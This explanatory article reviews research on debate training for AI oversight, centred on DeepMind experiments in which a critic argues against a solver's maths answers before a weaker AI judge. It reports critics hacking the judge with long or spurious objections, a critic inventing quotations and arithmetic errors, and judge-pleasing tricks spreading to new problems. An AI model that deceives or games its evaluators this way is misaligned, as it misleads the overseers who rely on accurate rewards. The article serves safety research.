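Accuracy under debate training peaks a modest 2.1 points above the baseline's peak, which is 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and the answer checker. The comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the checker. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more that accuracy under debate didn't decline after its peak, because when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't see that accuracy has peaked and stop training in time.

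### What the critic learned

Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he received more reward for defeating Alice. His critiques convinced the judge when they identified real gaps in her reasoning, but seldom won a majority of the votes when they quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

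The result depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and Bob won on almost every problem, while Alice's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

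In their commentary on the results, the researchers say that Bob may lie. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they want Bob to attack it as hard as he can, whatever the facts. This goal is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium.

A dishonest critic can still be useful. The DeepMind researchers describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. This could happen if, for example, the objections made the judge reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge would be wrong about most right answers but would still accept them six times as often as wrong ones, so Alice would have a reason to solve the problem. She would have no such reason if the judge rejected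 95% of both.

The debaters used worse tactics when the judge was weaker. When the judge had no private reasoning and had to keep its replies under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge, although she also used capital letters and made accusations. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

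### Whether the critic has to learn too

Debate is expected to work because the opponent keeps looking for new flaws, so a fixed critic might not work as well. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, Alice did no better than the baseline, or did worse, when the critic didn't learn.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated how accurate the model would be if it always submitted whichever of ten solutions the judge rated highest. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones didn't measurably raise it further.

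The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of ten responses can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often, while a long training run can develop rare ones. Alice may also eventually learn to exploit a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's researchers say their results don't settle the matter, and a stronger critic might help on harder problems or once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

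### Learning to convince the judge of the truth

In two further experiments, the DeepMind researchers kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to determine Bob's reward. In the first, Bob had to say whether each solution was correct and learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, Bob was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or refuting it, and improved only slowly.

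A model can therefore learn to recognise a wrong answer without learning to convince the judge that it is wrong. The premise needs the honest debater to do both. If the judge had reliably decided small points correctly, Bob should have been able to win by finding the right point to raise. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change, but they didn't investigate the cause. Bob also had a harder job than an ordinary critic because he had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

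The slow progress doesn't show that lying is easier. Testing that would require training a matching critic with a reward for leading the judge to the wrong verdict, which the DeepMind team didn't do. In the closest variant, they kept the ordinary rewards but told Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, also told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion.

At first Alice followed the instruction to give wrong answers, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored the instruction, solved the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and convincing the judge of them.

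The researchers think Alice changed because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The premise predicts this for Alice, but she also abandoned the instruction when she trained without a critic, so Bob's criticism can't have been the main reason. Bob's lies kept working. The test is also mild, because a model's learned deceptive habit may be much harder to remove than an instruction.

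### How accurate the rewards are

Training can only be as good as the verdicts it rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, measures the accuracy of such verdicts without training anything. A stronger model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only from the solver. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by the same team, adds mathematics and gives the change in the judge's accuracy:

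| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.5 (unclear) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 (unclear) |
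| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 (unclear) |

In the May experiments on code and logic, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The successful judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts researchers reviewed from full debates. For gpt-oss-20B on code, that share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing.

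Judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. On code, Qwen3.5-35B judged 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics probably err more on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop, but the researchers suspect the judge was often just agreeing with the critic.

That is a serious weakness if the critic is going to be trained. The critics in these tests weren't rewarded for attacking a solution, whereas DeepMind's rewards led Bob to stop agreeing. One commenter on the June update objected that the format was "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant, rather than adversarial debate. The results show that an untrained critic can improve the rewards at the start of training, but not that the rewards stay accurate once the critic learns which arguments the judge accepts. Developers also can't assume that any AI judge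 will work, since Carro and colleagues found that debates between untrained models helped people but not most weaker AI judges.

### Why no run has shown an honest equilibrium

The DeepMind researchers looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob clearly improved for about the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle in which debaters forget how to catch lies and then start lying again.

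This is evidence that training stabilized, but perhaps only at a local equilibrium, because the check used opponents from nearby points in the same run rather than a new Bob trained against the finished Alice. Any equilibrium would also apply only to the game with the word limit, since Bob could win far more often without it.

The debaters also did not both play honestly. Bob attacked correct answers because his reward gave him no reason to do anything else. Alice was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems. The limits of her ability must explain some of those mistakes, but not all of them, because training with the answer checker produced better results.

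Guan and Hou tried to train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate. The prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities remained unreliable, and in a sample debate they stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that even when a protocol has good incentives at equilibrium, a model may not be able to learn to play that equilibrium. This is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence of a flaw in this protocol because their models were small, their debates were shallow, and the prover never learned enough for its incentives to be tested.

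### From mathematics to questions without known answers

Mathematics is a favourable subject for debate training because each problem has one right answer, and DeepMind's main judge could find it without help about two-thirds of the time. On a question about research strategy or the quality of an essay, the judge may have to rely on the debate alone. The DeepMind researchers expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such questions.

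The task may have been harder than necessary because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob found a mistake in one step, the answer could still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out. This removes some of the advantage debate usually gets from narrowing the dispute.

Another of their experiments suggests how judge hacking might spread. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn a trick on a few hard-to-check questions and use it everywhere.

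Results can differ even between subjects where answers are easy to check. Arcadia Alignment found that letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

The DeepMind researchers propose using a stronger model's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth on subjects without known answers. This would let them detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not errors both models share.

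The evidence so far supports the training claim for some debate games and contradicts it for others. When the critic had a word limit, DeepMind's model gave more accurate answers and kept doing so. Without the limit, the critic got better at winning while the answers got worse. The researchers could tell which rules worked because they had the correct answers to the problems. On the questions where people most need debate, a developer would have to choose the rules without knowing the answers.
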